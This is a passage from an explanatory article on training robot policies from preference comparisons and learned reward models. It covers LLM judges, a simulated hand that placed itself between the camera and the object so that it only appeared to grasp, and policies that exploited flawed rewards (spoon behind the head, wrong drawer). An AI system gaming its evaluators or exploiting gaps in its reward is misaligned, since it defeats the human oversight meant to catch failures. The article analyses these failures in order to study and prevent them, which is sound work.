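Each clip consisted of six moments spread evenly over a longer recording. The judge was GPT-5-mini, and the program asked it each question several times and took the majority answer.

The reward model was a transformer with three outputs, one for each criterion. Training fitted each output to the answers for its own criterion with the Bradley–Terry formula. The program then added the three scores:

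score = 1.5 × velocity + 1.0 × stability + 0.1 × smoothness

On stairs and obstacles, Chen and colleagues raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 to discourage stumbling. Suppose that from one step to the next the velocity score rises by 0.2, stability falls by 0.1 and smoothness falls by 0.5. The total rises by 0.15 with the weights for flat ground and hills, but only by 0.075 with those for stairs and obstacles.

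The policy receives the change in the score, not the score itself:

reward at step t = score(t) − score(t−1)

This resembles potential-based shaping, but it has no γ and no base reward. Including γ would have defeated the purpose, because all policies would then have earned the same total and the robot would have had nothing to learn. Without it, the discounted total over an endless walk is

−score(0) + (1 − γ) × [score(1) + γ score(2) + γ² score(3) + …]

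Training used a γ of 0.99, so apart from the starting score, this is one hundredth of what the robot would earn if the score were the reward. The best policy is therefore the same in both cases.

The subtraction does help when a fall ends the episode. It cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, which could otherwise make every score negative and let the robot gain by falling early. As long as the program scores the fallen robot before starting a new episode, the total is also the same as if the robot had lain there forever, so the robot can never escape low scores by falling.

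Chen and colleagues found that using the score itself as the reward slowed learning and made the final results much worse on every terrain. The best policy should be the same either way, so the gap probably comes from easier learning or from the cancelled constant.

### Results on four terrains

For the main test, Chen and colleagues collected 500 pairs of clips for each reward model and trained five policies with each reward. They graded the policies with the expert's terms for speed and turning. On hills, stairs and obstacles, the terrain became more difficult whenever a robot succeeded, and robots that reached more difficult terrain got more credit.

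By the end of training, the policies trained on the language model's judgments did at least as well as those trained on the expert reward on all four terrains, and better on some. They also had the smallest speed errors when Chen and colleagues commanded forward speeds between 0.4 and 1.0 metres a second, which is no faster than a gentle human walk. The tests were all in simulation, with no trial on a real robot.

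The two automated methods did worse, but neither comparison was fair. In one, a language model wrote reward code from the same prompts. Learning was sometimes faster with this code but levelled off at lower scores. Chen and colleagues do not describe a search like Eureka's, which compares 80 candidates. The other method, from Jian and colleagues, was run without the expert reward it was designed to supplement, and it failed to learn useful walking.

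The comparison with the expert has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues report that their robot kept its height, roll and pitch closer to the ideal than the expert-trained one did. But they told the language model that the target height was 34 centimetres, while the expert reward they printed has no term for height. Their robot did better at least partly because of this difference.

Chen and colleagues then checked the judge's answers on 100 pairs of clips. They used the expert reward as the answer key, split into three parts for the separate questions:

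| How they asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall answer | 63% | – | – | – |
| The prompt of Jian and colleagues | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Three prompts, repeated questions | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Separate prompts clearly helped with velocity. The gain for stability could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The table also does not show that three answers are better than one overall, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often the combined score agreed with the full expert reward.

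The 98 percent for smoothness is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt gives the language model the total change in commands and a count of stumbles, leaving it little to do except compare two pairs of numbers. A few lines of code could make this comparison without errors, and a formula can also measure the speed error exactly.

In the drone study, agreement between the annotator and the formula was about as low as the overall figures here. Merk and colleagues took this as a sign that the formula was flawed, while Chen and colleagues assumed the formula was right. If Chen and colleagues are correct, the language model's answers were a noisy copy of the expert's, and training succeeded despite the noise. Asking each question once gave nearly the same final result as asking several times, though learning was a little slower at first.

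Removing criteria had a much larger effect. With 2,000 pairs of clips, the robot learned almost nothing from a reward for velocity alone or for velocity and stability together. It learned something from smoothness alone, and all three criteria together scored nearly twice as high as the best pair. The effect of smoothness is surprising because its weight was 0.1. This may be partly because Bradley–Terry scores spread further apart when a judge is more consistent, and the judge was most consistent about smoothness. A weight of 0.1 on widely spread scores can have as much influence as a weight of 1 on narrowly spread ones.

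Chen and colleagues also varied the weights. The results hardly changed across a range of large weights for velocity and stability, but high weights for smoothness led to poor results. They conclude that a designer only needs to know which criteria matter more. That is harder to judge than it sounds, because smoothness needed the smallest weight even though their test with criteria removed showed it was indispensable.

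### The engineering that remained

Chen and colleagues' appendix shows that they still used task-specific reward engineering and domain expertise, which they describe their method as "completely eliminating". They chose the three criteria and decided which numbers the language model would see for each. Their prompts set the body height, told the model to count errors in speed three times as heavily as errors in turning, and recommended a trot, in which diagonally opposite feet move together. They also set the three weights by hand and changed one of them for stairs and obstacles.

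Prompts can contain mistakes, just as formulas can. In the velocity prompt, very small errors "should still be slightly preferred over perfect tracking", which is presumably the opposite of what was intended. This mistake seems to have done little harm, perhaps because the language model ignored it or because perfect tracking almost never occurs. The stability prompt specifies minimal vertical motion, even though the robot has to climb stairs, so it has the same conflict as the expert formula.

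The prompts also omit most of the terms in the expert reward that protect the robot. None of them gives the language model the torques, joint accelerations, joint limits, or thigh and calf collisions. The model therefore cannot penalize a robot for straining its motors, and the main results would not reveal the strain because they measure only speed and turning. Strain does no damage in a simulator, but a designer might have to add some of those penalties back for a real Go2.

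The method still saved a good deal of work. Nobody had to label clips, and the policy trained without the expert formula. The designers expressed most of their knowledge in sentences, which are easier to write and check than a weight of −0.00000025 on squared joint accelerations. The method also needed less adjustment between terrains. Jian and colleagues changed ten of eleven weights and added a term when they moved their expert reward from flat ground to stairs, whereas Chen and colleagues kept the same prompts and changed one of three weights.

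## A robot hand that only appeared to grasp, and what judges cannot see

In the project that taught Hopper its backflip, people also compared clips of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to hold it, and the judges approved. OpenAI published an animation of the hand and wrote that in some tasks the method can produce policies that "trick the evaluators", though nothing in the program intended to deceive anyone. The judges saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. They could therefore give either pose a good label, and hovering in front of an object is probably easier to learn than gripping it.

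The team then drew thick white lines in the scene to help the judges estimate depth. This was a sensible fix, but the team made it only after someone noticed that the hand was empty. The judges' answers had indicated a successful grasp. OpenAI does not explain how the team discovered the fault.

### Five conditions for correcting a failure

The hand is a good test of the claim that comparisons spare the designer from foreseeing failures. Leike and colleagues made a strong version of this claim when they wrote that the method "means that a human can spot and correct any undesired behaviours". For any particular failure, that is true only if all of the following happen:

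1. The policy produces the failure while people are still labelling.
2. The program shows the judge a clip of it.
3. The judge notices the failure and prefers the other clip.
4. The label changes the reward model so that it gives the failure a low score, including in situations that no clip showed.
5. Training on the new reward model makes the policy stop.

A designer who writes a penalty by hand sets the low score directly, without a clip or judge, but has to think of the failure first. If each of the five events needed for a judge to correct a failure happened nine times out of ten, independently of the others, 41 percent of failures would still go uncorrected. The robot hand's judges saw the failure but did not recognise it.

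### Failures that appear after the labels stop

A judge can reject only what the robot has already done. The usual answer, as with Hopper, is to keep asking people for judgements as the policy improves, but their time is limited, so they are asked less often as training goes on. On the schedule that Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, the labelling rate falls to a tenth of its initial value after 18 million steps. A collision penalty in a formula still applies in full at that point, whereas a reward model can only extrapolate to new behaviour.

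Neither hand-written rewards nor rewards learned from preferences help with conditions that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated air is always still, no clip shows judges what a drone does in a gust, and a hand-written penalty for tumbling in gusts never takes effect. Someone has to think of gusts and add them to the simulator.

### One clip in a thousand

Nine hundred comparisons show the judge 1,800 clips. Suppose the program picks the clips at random and a failure appears in a fraction f of them. The probability that the judge never sees the failure is then

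(1 − f)¹⁸⁰⁰

| How common the failure is | Chance that the judge never sees it | Clips needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 clip in 100 | practically zero | 300 |
| 1 clip in 1,000 | 16.5% | 3,000 |
| 1 clip in 10,000 | 83.5% | 30,000 |

The rarest of these failures occurs in one 1.5-second clip in 10,000, or about once in four hours of operation. Hopper practised for about 70 hours, or 168,000 clips, so it would have failed this way about 17 times. A robot that works an eight-hour shift among people would do so about twice a day, which is far too often if the failure is a collision. A judge who takes four seconds for each pair of clips would need nearly 17 hours to get through 30,000 clips.

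These figures understate the chance of missing a failure that requires some skill, such as a bad landing after a full turn. A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, so only 1,350 clips came from training. The chance of missing the failure rises to 26 percent if it appears in one clip in 1,000, and to 87 percent if it appears in one in 10,000.

In practice the program looks for pairs on which its reward models disagree. For 900 comparisons, it would search 18,000 clips, ten times as many as it shows. If the reward models always disagreed strongly about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 clips, the chance of missing it would fall from 83.5 to 16.5 percent. But reward models that learn from the same labels can make the same mistake, and then the program is less likely to show the failure than if it had chosen clips at random.

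A designer can also look for rare failures, for example by starting many simulated flights close to an obstacle. The judge then sees more near-collisions, but the designer has to suspect beforehand that collisions are the problem.

### Forces, wobbles and blind spots

Judges cannot see some failures even when they happen in the clip. A four-legged robot standing still with its legs relaxed looks the same as one pressing its feet outwards against the floor and straining its motors. Christiano and colleagues could drop the torque penalties from their simulated tasks, but on a real robot this unseen strain overheats the motors.

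Fast changes in a drone's turning rate are also hard to see. Suppose the policy commands a turning rate of 1 radian a second in one direction and then in the other, switching fifty times a second. If the drone follows exactly, it turns by about 1 degree and back again every 0.04 seconds. A video with 25 frames a second shows it at the same point of every wobble, so the drone appears steady while its motors speed up and slow down 25 times a second. The annotator who judged the power loop found turning rates, thrust and energy use hard to see.

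The designer could display these quantities, perhaps as a bar that grows with the torque, just as the white lines displayed depth. But a designer who knows torque matters enough to add the bar could write a penalty for it instead.

Using several camera views requires less foresight from the designer. A side camera would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, and a designer might add one as a general precaution without having thought of that particular fault. A second, edge-on view of a power loop would show a drone drifting out of the loop's plane. Adding a second view is probably the best reply to the case of the robot hand, but it slows each comparison because the judge must watch four animations instead of two, and torque is not visible from any angle.

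The rules for judges can also hide a fault. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. This keeps judges from guessing, but it also discourages them from acting on a suspicion that something is wrong behind the hand. If a judge answers "can't tell", the program discards the comparison, so the reward model never learns that blocking the view is bad.

A hard limit used alongside the learned reward is often a better way to control forces. The controller can cap torque at a set value, so judges don't have to detect excessive torque. Kim, Kwon and colleagues used several safety limits of this general kind for their backflipping robot. The designer has to choose which quantity to limit and at what value, but doesn't have to foresee how the policy might misuse the motors or decide how to weigh torque against style. However, a limit constrains only the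 chosen quantity, so a torque limit would not have made the robot hand close around the object.

### A spoon behind the patient's head

Even when a judge notices a failure and labels it correctly, the reward model may learn the wrong lesson. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the video game CoinRun to illustrate this problem. If the coin has been on the right in every game a program has played, the program can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. A reward model makes the same mistake, called reward confusion, when it learns a coincidental cue instead of the real cause of people's preferences.

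Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to reach a target with its arm, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by an expert policy, in which random actions replaced anywhere from none to all of the policy's own. A program then used the true reward to compare every pair of attempts, which gave 52,326 synthetic preferences per task, about 58 times as many labels as Hopper's backflip took.

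They checked each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between attempts it had not seen. Then they trained policies on the learned reward and on the true reward for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
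| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models were right about nearly all the comparisons, but the policies trained on them were much worse. The learning algorithm had found behavior that the reward model scored highly, so poor training was not the cause. For feeding, the learned reward gave the faulty policy 277 points on average and the good policy 124.

The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In most of the recordings, the spoon had approached from the front. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values for a spoon behind it. Ignoring the other parts of the reward, the true score is −|x|, but the reward model had learned something closer to −x. The two scores are identical when the spoon is in front of the mouth. When the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true score is −10 but the learned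 score is +10, which is higher than the score of 0 for reaching the mouth.

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster movement went with slightly higher rewards. The policy turned this slight advantage into a large one by spinning the arm far faster than any in the recordings. More labels raised success at feeding from 6 percent with 780 labels to 44 percent with 7,140 and 60 percent with 52,326. Success at scratching never rose above about 1 percent.

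Tien and colleagues then tried giving the reward models better information. The arm did far better at the reaching task when they removed the joint angles and speeds, which are irrelevant to it. This did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Scratching improved sharply when they added a signal for whether the robot had completed a proper scratch. For both improvements, the designers supplied knowledge about the task that comparisons were supposed to convey.

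A missing input did even more damage in a separate set of feeding runs. Success was 97 percent when the reward model received information about the food and 4 percent when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time. The judge can see the spill and label every pair correctly, but the reward model has no input that explains the labels.

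People who favour comparisons would recommend collecting more of them during training, since anyone who saw a spoon behind a patient's head would reject it. Tien and colleagues tried this. In each of fifty rounds, they labelled comparisons of ten attempts by the latest policy with one another and with the old recordings, then trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the policy still performed badly. Perhaps each correction just led the policy to another error. They call the experiment preliminary, and Christiano and colleagues got better results from labels collected during training, so it remains unclear how well this approach works.

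They also tried penalising the policy for behaviour unlike that in the recordings, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar the behaviour was. The policy exploited that network's errors too, and performance got even worse.

A hard limit could prevent the most alarming outcome by keeping the spoon out of the space behind the head. But the learned reward would still rise as the spoon moved back, so the highest-scoring permitted position would be at the edge of the forbidden space rather than at the mouth, unless the designer drew the edge there.

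These failures are not inevitable. Tien and colleagues found that, for a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the largest set of labels produced a reward model that scored the better policy higher. The reward for a backflip can be similarly simple. A reward model seems more likely to go wrong when success depends on several quantities whose importance changes during the task. High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule out such errors, because those comparisons come from the same kind of recordings as the training comparisons. Tien and colleagues also found that mistaken labels could make policies much worse while accuracy stayed high.

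### Reward models that a person can read

An engineer who could read the learned reward might catch the mistake about the spoon before any robot acted on it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried a readable reward with simulated fast jets. It replaces the neural network with a reward tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to a score. A tree might check whether the aircraft is within a certain distance of its target, then whether it is banking too steeply, and give a low score if it is.

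*Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), an earlier paper on the same idea, explains that expert pilots can recognize good handling but cannot directly say why, which makes flying well suited to this method. The tree turns their comparisons into explicit rules, which can also explain a particular flight's score or help to train and assess pilots.

In experiments on several handling tasks, trees with about 20 endpoints performed nearly as well as neural networks. All the labels were synthetic, and the paper leaves tests with real pilots to future work. We therefore don't know whether a tree this small can capture what an expert sees, or whether the expert would recognise the rules as their own. Experts might also disagree about what good handling is.

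A tree lets the designer inspect the rules after training instead of listing every failure beforehand. If no rule uses torque, the designer can see at once that the reward ignores it. The mistake about the spoon would be harder to spot. A rule that gives a high score whenever the spoon is less than 2 centimetres in front of the mouth looks sensible, but it also rewards a spoon behind the head, where that distance is negative. The tree would at least give every such spoon the same score, so the robot would gain nothing by moving the spoon further back.

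Researchers can examine neural networks too. Tien and colleagues calculated how a slight change in each input would change the learned reward. In the feeding task, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved back, though it should have started to fall once the spoon reached the mouth. The evidence was clear, but they had already seen the failure and were looking for its cause.

### Opening the wrong drawer

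Training on a reward model can make a failure more common even if the model ranks that failure below success. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction, so nobody labelled clips for the task. Before training on this reward, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1 percent.

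Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead used a signal from the simulator that rewarded only the requested task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, a small enough increase that it could be chance. A designer who watched only the success rate while training with Robometer would have thought training was going well.

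Robometer's overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time, but most failed attempts achieve almost nothing and are easy to recognise. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, the figure drops to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for an idealised form of training, in which the new policy has to stay close to the old one:

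new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

The constant β sets how closely the new policy must follow the old one. Suppose 17 percent of attempts open the right drawer and score 0.6, 14 percent open the wrong one and score 0.55, and the other 69 percent achieve nothing and score 0.2. With β at 0.5, the new frequencies are 28, 21 and 51 percent. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores less than opening the right one, because it mostly replaces attempts that score even less. It would become rarer only if it scored below about 0.31.

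The same could happen with a human judge. Many people would prefer a clip of an arm opening the wrong drawer to one of an arm waving in the air, since the first arm has at least learned to open drawers. Such partial credit makes comparisons useful early in training, but it does harm if the policy settles on the partial success.

The fault carried over to a real robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies for 120 attempts per reward. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2 percent of attempts after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0 percent after training on task completion and 8.3 percent before either kind of training. The 14-point gap between the two rewards has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A different reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same fault in simulation, so showing a judge the attempts on which the two models disagree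 might not have exposed it.

They also found a way to predict the problem before training, by running the initial policy, sorting its attempts by outcome and checking whether a failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. In a task where the arm had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would cause the problem. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement, but did not increase such failures in the other two.

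Their repair shows Robometer an edited version of each attempt, with every object the instruction does not mention back in its original place. An arm that opens the upper drawer then appears to have moved nothing. With this reward, success in simulation rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. Neither the check nor the repair needs human labels, but someone must first think of wrong-object failures as a category. The repair would not catch an arm that opens the right drawer too violently.

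Reward models that take instructions as input can also give contradictory rewards to the same recorded movement when someone rephrases the instruction, according to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026). *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how errors in a learned reward spread to the estimates of future reward and then to the policy. It avoids this by training the policy directly on preference labels, without a reward model. This removes one source of error, but the policy still gets no information about failures that the labels don't capture.

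### What fifty labels can teach

Recent methods try to learn more from a small number of labels. Most of their tests use synthetic preferences, which a program calculates from the true reward, so the labels are free of the mistake a human judge can make when a hovering hand looks like a grasp. The tests therefore mainly measure how well a method learns from the judge's answers.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses two ways a small set of labels misleads the policy. When a judge prefers one clip to another, ordinary training keeps widening the gap between the clips' scores, because a wider gap always fits the label better. *STAR* instead treats each label as correct with a probability slightly below 1. If that probability is 0.9, the best-fitting gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points, and training does not widen it further. *STAR* also draws the policy towards actions that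 the robot's stored experience supports, which gives it less opportunity to exploit scores that are only guesses.

On six simulated tasks with 100 to 4,000 synthetic labels, STAR averaged 94 percent of the score of a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method. On a running task, STAR overestimated the policy's future rewards by 7 percent, while two earlier methods overestimated them by 25 and 32 percent.

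The advantage was smaller with human labels. Bai and colleagues used existing human comparisons of recorded behaviour for three groups of tasks. STAR beat the best competing method by about 5 percent in one group and 3 percent in another, and did slightly worse than it in the third. They also taught simulated robots four new stunts, including another backflip for Hopper, using 50 human comparisons for each. They showed these results in videos but did not score them, and they tested nothing on a real robot.

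*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Each label applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't determine how the score is divided among the clip's moments. A five-moment clip with a total score of 5 might have earned 1 point at each moment, or all 5 at the last. Most methods still train the policy on the scores of single moments, but *PAWS* uses only the total. It trains the policy to imitate recorded clips, weighting each clip by exp(total / λ), where a smaller λ concentrates the training on the clips with the highest totals.

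With 500 synthetic labels, PAWS succeeded in an average of 78 percent of attempts across ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 73.5 percent for the best earlier method. When Taranovic and colleagues instead used the learned scores one moment at a time, success fell to between 63 and 67 percent. With only 50 labels, PAWS averaged about 51 percent and the best earlier method 50 percent.

Because the policy imitates recordings, it is less likely to enter places where the learned scores are wrong, such as the space behind a patient's head. But it can't learn a stunt that no recording contains, and it copies brief faults in otherwise good clips because every action in a clip gets the same weight.

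Taranovic and colleagues also tested PAWS with ten people who had not worked on the method. Each compared 50 pairs of videos of a simulated arm pressing a button and 50 pairs of it opening a door. Policies trained on their answers opened the door in up to 86 percent of attempts, compared with 77 percent for the best earlier method. For the button, the figures were 57 and 55 percent, too close to tell which method was better. Anyone can see in a video whether a door has opened, so these judges were unlikely to miss a failure.
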